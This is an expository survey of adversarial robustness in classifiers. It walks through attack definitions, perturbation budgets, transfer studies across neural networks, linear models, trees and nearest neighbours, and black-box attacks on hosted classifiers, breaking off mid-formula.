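# Limits of adversarial robustness across model families, and whether they are specific to neural networks

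## What adversarial robustness is, and four kinds of limit on it

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "panda" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. It is adversarially robust if it keeps assigning the right label after someone makes small changes to the input to fool it. An altered input that fools it is an adversarial example. Neural networks that recognise ordinary photographs very accurately still fail on adversarial examples that a person cannot tell from the originals. Neural networks are one model family, or kind of classifier. Others include linear models, which add up weighted features of the input, nearest-neighbour rules, which copy the label of the most similar stored example, and decision trees, which run an input through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Neural networks may fail because of how they are built and trained, or because of a limit that applies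 to every classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, still called the question open.

### History

The first cases came from spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words while keeping the message readable. The spammer misspelled words that counted towards spam and added words that counted towards ordinary mail. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the subject to this work and dispute the common belief that it began in 2014 with deep networks.

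*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made the problem famous and coined the term "adversarial example". To understand what an image network had learned, the researchers looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected to see the object or its background change. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. The researchers also fooled linear classifiers of handwritten digits, an early sign that the problem might not be limited to deep networks.

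### Norms, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph, which changed the label a network called GoogLeNet gave it from "panda" to "gibbon". The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers, or coordinates, one for each colour of each pixel. The pattern changed each number by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

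The 0.007 is a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. A budget must specify how the change is measured, and the literature mostly uses two measures. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that the l2 norm stays small when many pixels change a little and grows when a few pixels change a lot.

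One can convert between the two, but only in one direction without loss. Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so 3,072 coordinates, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A common l-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If the attacker moves every coordinate by the full amount, the l2 length of the change is

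$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 55.4 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74.$$

A classifier that withstands every l2 change up to 1.74 therefore withstands every l-infinity change up to 8/255. The reverse does not follow, because turning a single black pixel white has an l2 length of √3, about 1.73, which fits the l2 budget but far exceeds the l-infinity budget. The conversion also depends on image size. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to about 12.2.

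Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst change within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker can always choose to make no change, and the gap can be large. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one type of neural network misread about 1 percent of the unaltered digits in MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten numerals, and 89.4 percent when the digits were altered within an l-infinity budget of 0.25. Its robust accuracy under that budget is therefore at most 10.6 percent, and could be lower, because a better attack might have fooled it on some of the rest.

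### Three definitions of an adversarial example

So far, "fooling" a classifier has meant making it give a wrong label, without specifying what that label is compared with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three comparisons in use. Here $h$ is the classifier, $c$ is the true labelling, $x$ is the original input and $x'$ is the altered input, which must lie within the budget.

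- Prediction change: $h(x') \neq h(x)$. The classifier gives the altered input a different label from the one it gave the original.
- Error region: $h(x') \neq c(x')$. The classifier gives the altered input a label that is false of the altered input. The error region is the set of all inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and the attacker has to reach it.
- Corrupted instance: $h(x') \neq c(x)$. The classifier gives the altered input a label that was false of the original.

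The definitions differ most clearly for a perfect classifier, one with $h = c$ everywhere. Its error region is empty, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget. Under the other two definitions the condition becomes $c(x') \neq c(x)$, which an attacker can meet wherever an input lies close enough to a true boundary between classes. Suppose the task is to call a grey square "light" if its brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 changes a square's brightness from 0.51 to 0.49. The perfect classifier now correctly answers "dark", but the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions both count this as a successful attack. The prediction-change definition can also be too lenient, since it counts a useless classifier that calls everything "panda" as perfectly robust.

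The choice of definition matters less for photographs. The three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original input and small changes never alter the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate image classifiers at small budgets. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that the error-region version usually can't be measured because nobody has labelled the altered inputs, so experimenters generally compare the prediction with the original image's label.

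For data other than images, the definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues analyzed monotone conjunctions, rules that answer "yes" to a string of bits exactly when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits, and the learned rule lists those 5 and 35 more. On random strings, their formulas give an average of about 20 bit flips to change the learned rule's prediction, but at most 6 to reach the error region. An attacker can set the five bits of the true rule to 1, which makes the right answer "yes" while the learned rule almost always still outputs "no". Measuring by prediction change therefore makes the learned rule look more than three times as robust as it is. Because a theorem about adversarial examples can hold under one definition and fail under another, the choice of definition matters, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend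 the error-region version as the default for theory.

### Attacks

All three definitions concern only whether an adversarial example exists within the budget. Finding one may be infeasible in practice, and the difficulty depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or works on a substitute model and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to fool another.

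An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, but many published evaluations called white-box have run only standard attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says any test should give the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and query access. It also says that a defence does not make a model more robust if it only lengthens the attacker's search from one second to ten.

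Most white-box attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the network does on input $x$ with label $y$. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

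It uses only the sign of the gradient because an l-infinity budget lets every coordinate move by ε regardless of the others, so the attacker moves each one the full distance in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the stronger version standard. It takes many smaller steps of size α, and after each step it projects the result back onto the nearest point within the budget:

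$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That is good evidence that other gradient methods would not do much better, but they note that an isolated point with higher loss could still exist where the search never reached.

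An attack poorly suited to a model can make the model look more robust than it is. Biggio and Roli give an example from malware detection. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, a support vector machine with a nonlinear decision boundary. The most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on 0.025 percent of the malicious files, and they attributed this robustness to the nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group wrote an attack that followed the gradient of the nonlinear function itself, and it evaded both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

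A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A defence is called empirical if the only evidence for it is that the attacks tried so far have failed, and certified if it comes with a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the prediction.

### Four kinds of limit

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, give four possible reasons why every known classifier of natural images has been vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The second and third both concern the resources needed for learning, so this report counts them as one. It adds a fourth kind of limit to cover neural networks in particular, which is that a robust classifier may exist and be learnable, but a given model family or training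 method may still miss it.

**No robust classifier exists for the data.** The highest robust accuracy that any classifier in a stated set could reach on a distribution is called its intrinsic robustness. Suppose two images with different true labels lie 0.04 apart in the l-infinity norm, and the perturbation budget is 0.03. The image halfway between them is within the budget of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. If such pairs are common, they limit robust accuracy under the corrupted-instance definition. Most theorems of this kind rely instead on concentration of measure, which in many high-dimensional distributions puts almost every point close to any set of noticeable probability, such as a classifier's error region. Diochnos and colleagues concede that the theorems proved up to 2018, including their own, do not cover image or speech distributions.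 Bubeck and colleagues also argue against this limit for images, because people seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly.

**A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data or computation.** Monotone conjunctions are an example. The true conjunction classifies every input correctly, so it is perfectly robust under the error-region definition. But *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that no learner can robustly learn monotone conjunctions from a number of examples polynomial in the number of bits $n$ if the adversary can flip a number of bits that grows faster than $\log n$.

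**A robust classifier exists, but the model family excludes it or the training method fails to find it.** Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre, and found adversarial examples near most points. Bubeck and colleagues object that the task is easy. A rule that classifies each point by whether its distance from the centre is above or below the average of the two radii withstands any l2 change smaller than half the difference between them. Sometimes the model family contains no robust rule. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and also give different points different outputs. A large enough neural network can represent such a function, but training may not find it.

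**No defence found so far reaches it.** This kind of limit rests on the record of past defences rather than on a theorem, so one defence that held would end it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks up to then, and that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be incorrect.

Only a failure by a model family or training method could be specific to neural networks, and showing that it is would require another family that does better on the same data at the same budget. A proof that no robust classifier exists applies to every family. Proofs about the difficulty of learning apply to every learner that meets their assumptions, which may not be all learners. For instance, the hardness result of Bubeck and colleagues covers methods that use the data only through averages over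 many examples. These include the usual ways of training linear models and neural networks, but not nearest neighbours, for which Bubeck and colleagues expect the same difficulty but have not proved it. The record of broken defences mostly concerns neural networks because researchers built most defences for them. It does not establish why the defences failed, since any of the other three limits could have produced the failures.

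## Six model families on handwritten digits: linear models and attacks that transfer

If adversarial examples came from something peculiar to neural networks, a classifier with no network in it ought to be safe. Linear models are the easiest place to check, because one can work out the worst possible change to their input exactly. A linear model multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results together with a constant. It then picks one of two labels according to whether the total, its score, is positive or negative:

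$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b.$$

Suppose the score is positive and the attacker wants it negative, with an l-infinity budget of ε. Changing coordinate $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the score by $w_i \delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, so the attacker does best by moving every coordinate the full distance against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The score then falls by

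$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. No other change within the budget lowers the score further. The fast gradient sign method therefore finds the worst case exactly for a linear model, though it only approximates it for a network.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose a linear model's 784 weights all have size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score shifts by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. If the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin, the contributions of ±0.01 mostly cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Both perturbations change every pixel by 0.1, but the first moves the score 28 times as far.

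Logistic regression, a common linear model, turns a score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 3.92 gives the correct label a probability of 98 percent. The chosen perturbation changes the score to −3.92, which gives the other label a probability of 98 percent. Random signs leave the score between 3.64 and 4.20 about two times in three, and the correct label then still has a probability of at least 97 percent.

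The chosen shift grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the random one grows only with its square root. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the chosen shift is about 388 times the random one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument against the earlier suspicion that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Even in a linear model, if it has enough inputs, many changes too small for an image file to record can add up to a large change in the output. They proposed that networks share this weakness because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

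Their experiments on digits fit the argument. A logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 percent of the unaltered digits and 99 percent after an attack with a budget of 0.25. The attack is exact for this model, so its robust accuracy at that budget is 1 percent. Under attack, a linear classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9 percent, compared with 89.4 percent for the neural network described earlier, so the network did slightly better, at least against this one-step attack.

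### How far a point lies from a linear boundary

A shift of 7.84 matters only if the score was below 7.84 to begin with. Doubling all the weights and the constant doubles the shift, but it also doubles every score and leaves every label as it was. What counts is the distance from the input to the boundary where the score is zero, and for a linear model there is an exact formula in each norm:

$$\text{l2 distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \text{l-infinity distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

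In the example, $\|w\|_2$ is 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 and $\|w\|_1$ is 78.4. A digit with a score of 3.92 lies 1.4 from the boundary in the l2 norm and 0.05 in the l-infinity norm, so an l-infinity budget of 0.1 is twice what the attacker needs. A digit with a score of 15.68 would lie 0.2 away in the l-infinity norm, so no attack with a budget of 0.1 could change its label.

A linear model is robust if its inputs lie far from its decision boundary, however many coordinates they have. For example, a linear rule can tell an all-black image from an all-white one by thresholding the average brightness at 0.5. Both images are then at an l-infinity distance of 0.5 from the boundary, whether they have 784 pixels or a million. High dimension makes a linear model vulnerable only when the classes differ slightly in each of many coordinates, or when training has picked a boundary that passes too close to the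 data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, worked out how large the average distance can be. They measured robustness as the smallest l2 change that alters the prediction, averaged over the data. Take a linear classifier that makes no mistakes on two equally common classes. A point of the positive class lies $f(x)/\|w\|_2$ from the boundary, and a point of the negative class lies $-f(x)/\|w\|_2$ from it. Averaging over both classes cancels the constant $b$ and leaves

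$$\rho(f) = \frac{1}{2} \, \frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\|w\|_2} \le \frac{1}{2} \|\mu_+ - \mu_-\|_2,$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average inputs of the two classes. The inequality holds because $w/\|w\|_2$ has length 1, and the dot product of such a vector with any other cannot exceed the other's length. The full theorem adds a term that grows with the error rate, since a classifier that gives every input the same label never changes its prediction.

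The bound applies to every linear classifier, whatever algorithm trained it. If the average "4" looks much like the average "5", a linear classifier that tells them apart accurately cannot be robust on average. Fawzi and colleagues built a small task to show that this limit does not apply to every model family. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. The vertical images are also very slightly brighter, with $a$ added to every pixel, and the horizontal ones are slightly darker, with $a$ subtracted.

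A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, but it cannot detect the direction of the line. With $d$ pixels its average distance from the boundary is $\sqrt{d}\,a$, which is also the most that the bound allows. For 2 × 2 images with $a$ = 0.05, that comes to 0.1. A quadratic classifier, which can multiply pairs of pixels, detects the direction directly with the rule

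$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3),$$

where pixels 1 and 2 form one column and pixels 3 and 4 the other. A vertical line gives the two brackets the same sign and a horizontal line gives them opposite signs, while any brightness added to all four pixels cancels out. The rule's average distance is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, however small $a$ is. Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, but the attacker needs a change seven times as long to fool the quadratic one.

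Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable when they are not flexible enough for the task. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, and the two explanations agree about linear models. Fawzi's group also proved a bound for quadratic classifiers, which uses the difference between matrices that record how pairs of pixels vary together instead of the difference between the class averages. They tested support vector machines on pairs of classes. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, and a function called a kernel allows the boundary to be curved. The group scaled every image to an l2 length of 1 and estimated the average distance from an image to the boundary.

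| Support vector machine | Test error, "4" against "5" | Average distance | Test error, aeroplanes against cars | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Radial kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Radial kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the nearest image of the other class was on average 0.72 away for the digits and 0.39 away for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The curved boundaries were more accurate on both datasets and further from the data on digits, but they added almost no robustness on photographs. The search for the smallest change could miss it when the boundary was curved, so the nonlinear machines may be less robust than the table suggests.

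On the digits, no error-free linear classifier could have an average distance above 0.14, a fifth of the distance to the nearest image of the other class. The bound for quadratic classifiers is 1.4 on digits and 0.87 on photographs, which is too high to rule anything out on these images. Any error-free classifier must change its label somewhere on the way to the nearest image of the other class, so its average distance already cannot exceed 0.72 on digits or 0.39 on photographs. The theorem therefore does not explain the quadratic machine's poor distance of 0.03 on photographs, and Fawzi and colleagues suggested that a better training algorithm might improve it.

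They also showed that, for a linear classifier, a random change that alters at most 1 percent of predictions can be longer than the worst-case change by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 784$ pixels, their formulas give a factor between about 9 and 19. The linear machine's measured values on digits were 0.97 for random changes and 0.08 for worst-case changes, a factor of about 12. Robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker, even for a linear classifier.

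### Spam filters and support vector machines

Spammers had exploited linear scores a decade earlier. In a typical spam filter, each input records whether a certain word appears in the message, so adding or removing a word moves the score by that word's weight. If the spammer can change only a limited number of words, the best attack changes those with the largest weights. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game against naive Bayes, a simple filter that adds up the evidence from each word. They computed the spammer's smallest set of changes and then adjusted the filter to counter it. Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the weights, and showed that an attacker can find nearly the smallest changes needed to evade a linear filter just by sending it messages and observing how it classifies them.

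A curved boundary has no single set of weights to follow, so in the attack on malware detectors mentioned earlier, Biggio and colleagues (2013) used the gradient of the score at the current input instead, took a small step, and recomputed it. By then researchers had broken linear filters, nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks with essentially the same method. Nobody had yet compared many families systematically on the same data, or measured how often an input built to fool one family would also fool the others.

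### The 2016 transfer study

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made that comparison on MNIST in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The sixth classifier was an ensemble that took a majority vote of the other five.

The researchers used the fast gradient sign method to attack the network, logistic regression and nearest neighbours. For nearest neighbours, they first had to replace the abrupt choice of the closest digit with a smooth weighted average, which has a gradient. For the support vector machine, they moved the digit towards the boundary along the weight vector of the correct class. A decision tree has no gradient, only a series of tests such as "is pixel 300 brighter than 0.5?" that lead to a leaf with a label. The attack on it starts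 from the leaf the digit reached, finds a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes only the pixels that determine the path to that leaf.

The researchers first measured transfer within a family. They split the training set into five separate parts of 10,000 digits and trained one model of each kind on each part, which gave 25 models. They then made 10,000 adversarial examples against each model and tested them on the other four models of the same kind. Examples made against one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94 percent of the time. For neural networks the rate was at least 49 percent. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models were fooled less often, but some examples transferred in every family.

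The linear argument explains why attacks transfer between the logistic regressions. Two linear models that learn the same task from different sets of digits tend to learn similar weights, and an attack on one depends only on the signs of its weights. Suppose a second model also has 784 weights of size 0.1, and their signs match the first model's on three quarters of the pixels. The attack computed on the first model moves the second model's score by (588 − 196) × 0.01 = 3.92, which is half the effect of an attack computed on the second model and 14 times the effect of random signs.

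To measure transfer between families, the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 training digits. Logistic regression was the best source of attacks on most of the other models. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43 percent of the examples made on logistic regression, the decision tree 87.42 percent and the ensemble 44.14 percent. Across all sources, the tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20 and 89.29 percent of examples. The neural network was the least vulnerable, at 0.82 to 38.27 percent. These ranges cover whole columns of the results, so they may include examples made on the tree or the network itself.

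The ranking is evidence against a special weakness in neural networks, but it is weaker evidence that they are especially robust. If the 38.27 percent includes examples made on the network itself, the attack fooled the network in fewer than four cases in ten even when aimed directly at it. Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled a different network 89.4 percent of the time with the same method and the same budget of 0.25. A stronger attack might have raised the network's error rate and produced examples that transferred better.

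### Attacks on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers whose workings they could not see. Amazon and Google both offered services that automatically trained a classifier on a customer's data. The researchers uploaded the MNIST training set and received classifiers that were about 92 percent accurate on test digits. From then on, they used only the labels these classifiers returned.

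The researchers began with 100 digits, used the hosted classifier to label them, and trained a rough substitute on those labels. They then made a new digit from each one by shifting it in the direction to which the substitute's output for that label was most sensitive, and used the hosted classifier to label the new digits too. This doubled the collection, and the new digits tended to fall where their labels gave the most information about the boundary. Three rounds brought the total to 800 queries. The researchers then ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, with a budget of 0.3, and sent the results to the hosted classifier. The table gives the share it misclassified.

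| Queries | Amazon, network as substitute | Amazon, logistic regression as substitute | Google, network as substitute | Google, logistic regression as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with a refined search | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

After the attack, the researchers found a page of Amazon's documentation saying the service used logistic regression. That explains why a logistic regression made such a good substitute at 800 queries. Google had not disclosed its method. The researchers also tried to defend Google's service by adding adversarial digits to the training set and training a new classifier. A new attack still fooled this classifier 94.2 percent of the time after three rounds and 100 percent after six.

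These experiments showed that an attacker needs neither the model nor its training data. Later attacks, covered in a section on black-box defences, need only queries, not a substitute model.

### What transfer can prove

The 2016 study shows that classifiers other than neural networks also have adversarial examples, because each successful attack proves that the classifier it fooled is vulnerable at that input. Undefended models from several very different families have many such examples. Papernot and colleagues also described existing machine learning approaches as vulnerable in general, regardless of structure, but their experiments do not support a claim that broad.

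The budgets were large. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, and the attacks on Amazon and Google could change each pixel by up to 0.3. That is about ten times the budget of 8/255 common for CIFAR-10, so a model that fails at 0.3 might do well at 0.03. People can still read digits altered by 0.3, so a correct answer exists. A budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than guess.

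The attacks also changed the images by unequal amounts. Papernot and colleagues tuned most of the attacks in the comparison between families to the same average size, 11.5 percent in the l1 norm. The attack on trees had no setting to tune, and its changes averaged 1.05 percent. Because these changes were about a tenth as large, a low rate of transfer from trees is weak evidence about the other families' robustness. The small size may also explain why trees resisted examples made on other trees, which Papernot and colleagues attribute to trees having no gradient. *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* (2023) argues more generally that an attack's success rate means little unless its distortion of the image is also measured.

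The high error rates on trees may also reflect the size of the pixel changes rather than how the attacker chose them. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a tree can split on whether a pixel contains any ink. A budget of 0.25 can raise a black background pixel above such a threshold, regardless of the direction the attacker chose. The study reported no test with random noise of the same size, which would have separated the two effects. Its transfer rates also count every digit the target misclassified, including some it would have misclassified without an attack.

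Apart from the one attempt on Google's service, nobody had tried to make these classifiers robust. Families may differ much more in how much a defence helps them than in how they behave undefended. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their network on adversarial digits, its error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2 percent or higher. A linear model has less room to improve, because the distance between the class averages limits its robustness. Nearest neighbours and trees also have robust versions, which the next section covers.

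Transfer also doesn't show that robustness is impossible. Two classifiers can fail on the same input because no classifier could get it right, or because they learned the same fragile feature, as the two logistic regressions with similar weights would. A theorem discussed in a later section predicts transfer between any two classifiers of certain data, but observing transfer alone can't show that the theorem's premises hold.

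### Transfer between current models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, addressed several of these weaknesses. They compared nine classifiers of tabular data (data in rows and columns) and let every attack move an input by a distance of at most 0.5. Two were ensembles of decision trees: a random forest, which averages many trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Five were neural networks trained on the task. The last two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, were transformers, the kind of network used in language models. Their developers train them in advance on synthetic tables, and they label a new row using labelled rows supplied with it.

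The attack used gradient steps first, then an evolutionary search, which needs no gradient and so works on trees. It also had to keep the data logically valid, so a salary, for example, could not become negative. The table shows the results on a set of credit applications. Each figure is the share of cases in the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly. The last column gives this share for the most damaging set of examples made on a different model.

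| Model | Unaltered | Attacked directly | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| VIME (network) | 67.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| STG (network) | 66.0% | 52.6% | 59.8% |
| TabPFNv2 (pre-trained) | 59.7% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| TabICL (pre-trained) | 59.6% | 10.2% | 8.8% |

Adversarial examples made on VIME, a neural network, cut the random forest's accuracy to 6.5 percent, although the forest had looked much more robust than most of the networks under the direct attack. Adversarial examples therefore existed for most of the rows on which the direct attack, an evolutionary search, had failed to find any. A ranking of families by one attack can thus be badly wrong even at equal budgets, and testing with transferred examples can catch the error with little compute.

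STG, a network that learns which columns to ignore, kept 52.6 percent under direct attack and at least 59.8 percent under every transferred one. It was also the hardest of the nine models to fool directly on the other two datasets, which cover phishing addresses and intensive-care patients. An attack designed for STG might do better. But the most and least robust models in this comparison were both neural networks, so being a neural network predicts little about a model's robustness on this kind of data. Transfer also depended heavily on the dataset. The VIME examples sharply lowered the random forest's score on credit data, but on phishing addresses they lowered it only from 95.9 to 80.5 percent.

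Comparisons on photographs today are mostly between convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate every patch to every other. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 such models on attacked images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This method is called adversarial training. They also used ordinarily trained versions of the same models. They then made adversarial examples on small models and tested them on larger ones, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

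Adversarial examples made on ordinary models reduced average accuracy to 32.88 percent on other ordinary models and 48.09 percent on adversarially trained ones. When the examples came from adversarially trained models, accuracy on adversarially trained targets fell to 13.16 percent. The targets are the same, so a difference in their accuracy on clean images cannot explain the drop. Awad and colleagues infer that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so the same examples fool them. Withstanding examples from ordinary models is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, likewise found that results on ordinary models do not always hold for defended ones.

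How well an attack transfers between convolutional networks and transformers depends on the attack. Awad and colleagues found that projected gradient descent transferred poorly between them, while a method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one transferred much better. *STROKE* (2026) tested small occlusions covering about 2 percent of an image and reports moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between convolutional networks and transformers. Transfer within one design can be very strong. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured success rates of 91.1 to 93.4 percent between vision transformers and 72 to 82.4 percent between convolutional networks. At least part of the transfer between today's networks probably comes from what they have in common, because the choice of design and attack should matter much less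 than this if every image classifier had to fail on the same altered images.

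## Nearest neighbours and decision trees: families whose robustness can be computed

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier returns the most common label among the k stored examples closest to the input. Its output, like a decision tree's, is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the boundary, so the fast gradient sign method has no gradient to follow.

This does not protect either family, because an attacker can look directly for the nearest region with a different label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, built an attack on the fact that these regions have simple shapes. With k = 1, an input $z$ belongs to the region of stored example $a$ if it is closer to $a$ than to every other stored example $b$. Writing out the squared distances gives

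$$\|z-a\|^2 \le \|z-b\|^2 \iff 2(b-a)\cdot z \le \|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2.$$

The condition is linear in $z$, so the region has flat sides. A leaf of a decision tree is an even simpler region, a box, because each question limits one coordinate. Standard optimisation software quickly finds the point in such a region closest to a given input. The attack does this for every region with a different label and keeps the closest of these points.

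Finding that point gives the smallest change that works and proves that no smaller one does. The drawback is that the number of regions can grow quickly with k. With k = 1 there is one region for each stored example, but with k = 3 there can be one for each set of three, or about 1.3 billion for 2,000 examples. For larger k and for forests, Yang and colleagues search only the regions around some of the nearest examples with a different label, so their search no longer proves that no smaller change works.

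The exact attack succeeded with much smaller changes than earlier attacks. In distinguishing MNIST 1s from 7s, it fooled a one-neighbour classifier with an average l-infinity change of 0.070. A version of the smoothed-neighbour attack from the 2016 transfer study needed 0.262, which would make the classifier seem almost four times as robust as it is. On single decision trees, the 2016 attack needed 0.219 and the exact attack needed 0.123. Yang and colleagues had first compressed each digit to 25 numbers, so these distances are not comparable with limits on pixel changes.

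### Noisy labels and the number of neighbours

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) found in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that, as the training set grows without limit, the robustness of nearest neighbours depends on k and on whether the labels are noisy.

Suppose that 10 percent of the labels around an input are wrong at random. With k = 3, an attacker can look for a nearby point whose three closest training examples are all mislabelled. The chance of this at any one point is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. But a large enough training set has thousands of separate groups of three within a tiny distance of the input. Among 5,000 groups, the chance that at least one is entirely mislabelled is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3 percent. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed k, the smallest change that fools the classifier shrinks to zero as the training set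 grows, wherever both labels have a positive probability that varies continuously with the input.

This problem does not show up in clean accuracy. With 10 percent label noise everywhere, the clean accuracy of the one-neighbour rule approaches 1 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 82 percent, as the training set grows, compared with a best possible 90 percent. Its robust accuracy approaches zero at every positive perturbation budget.

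The cure is to let k grow with the training set. If k is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n},$$

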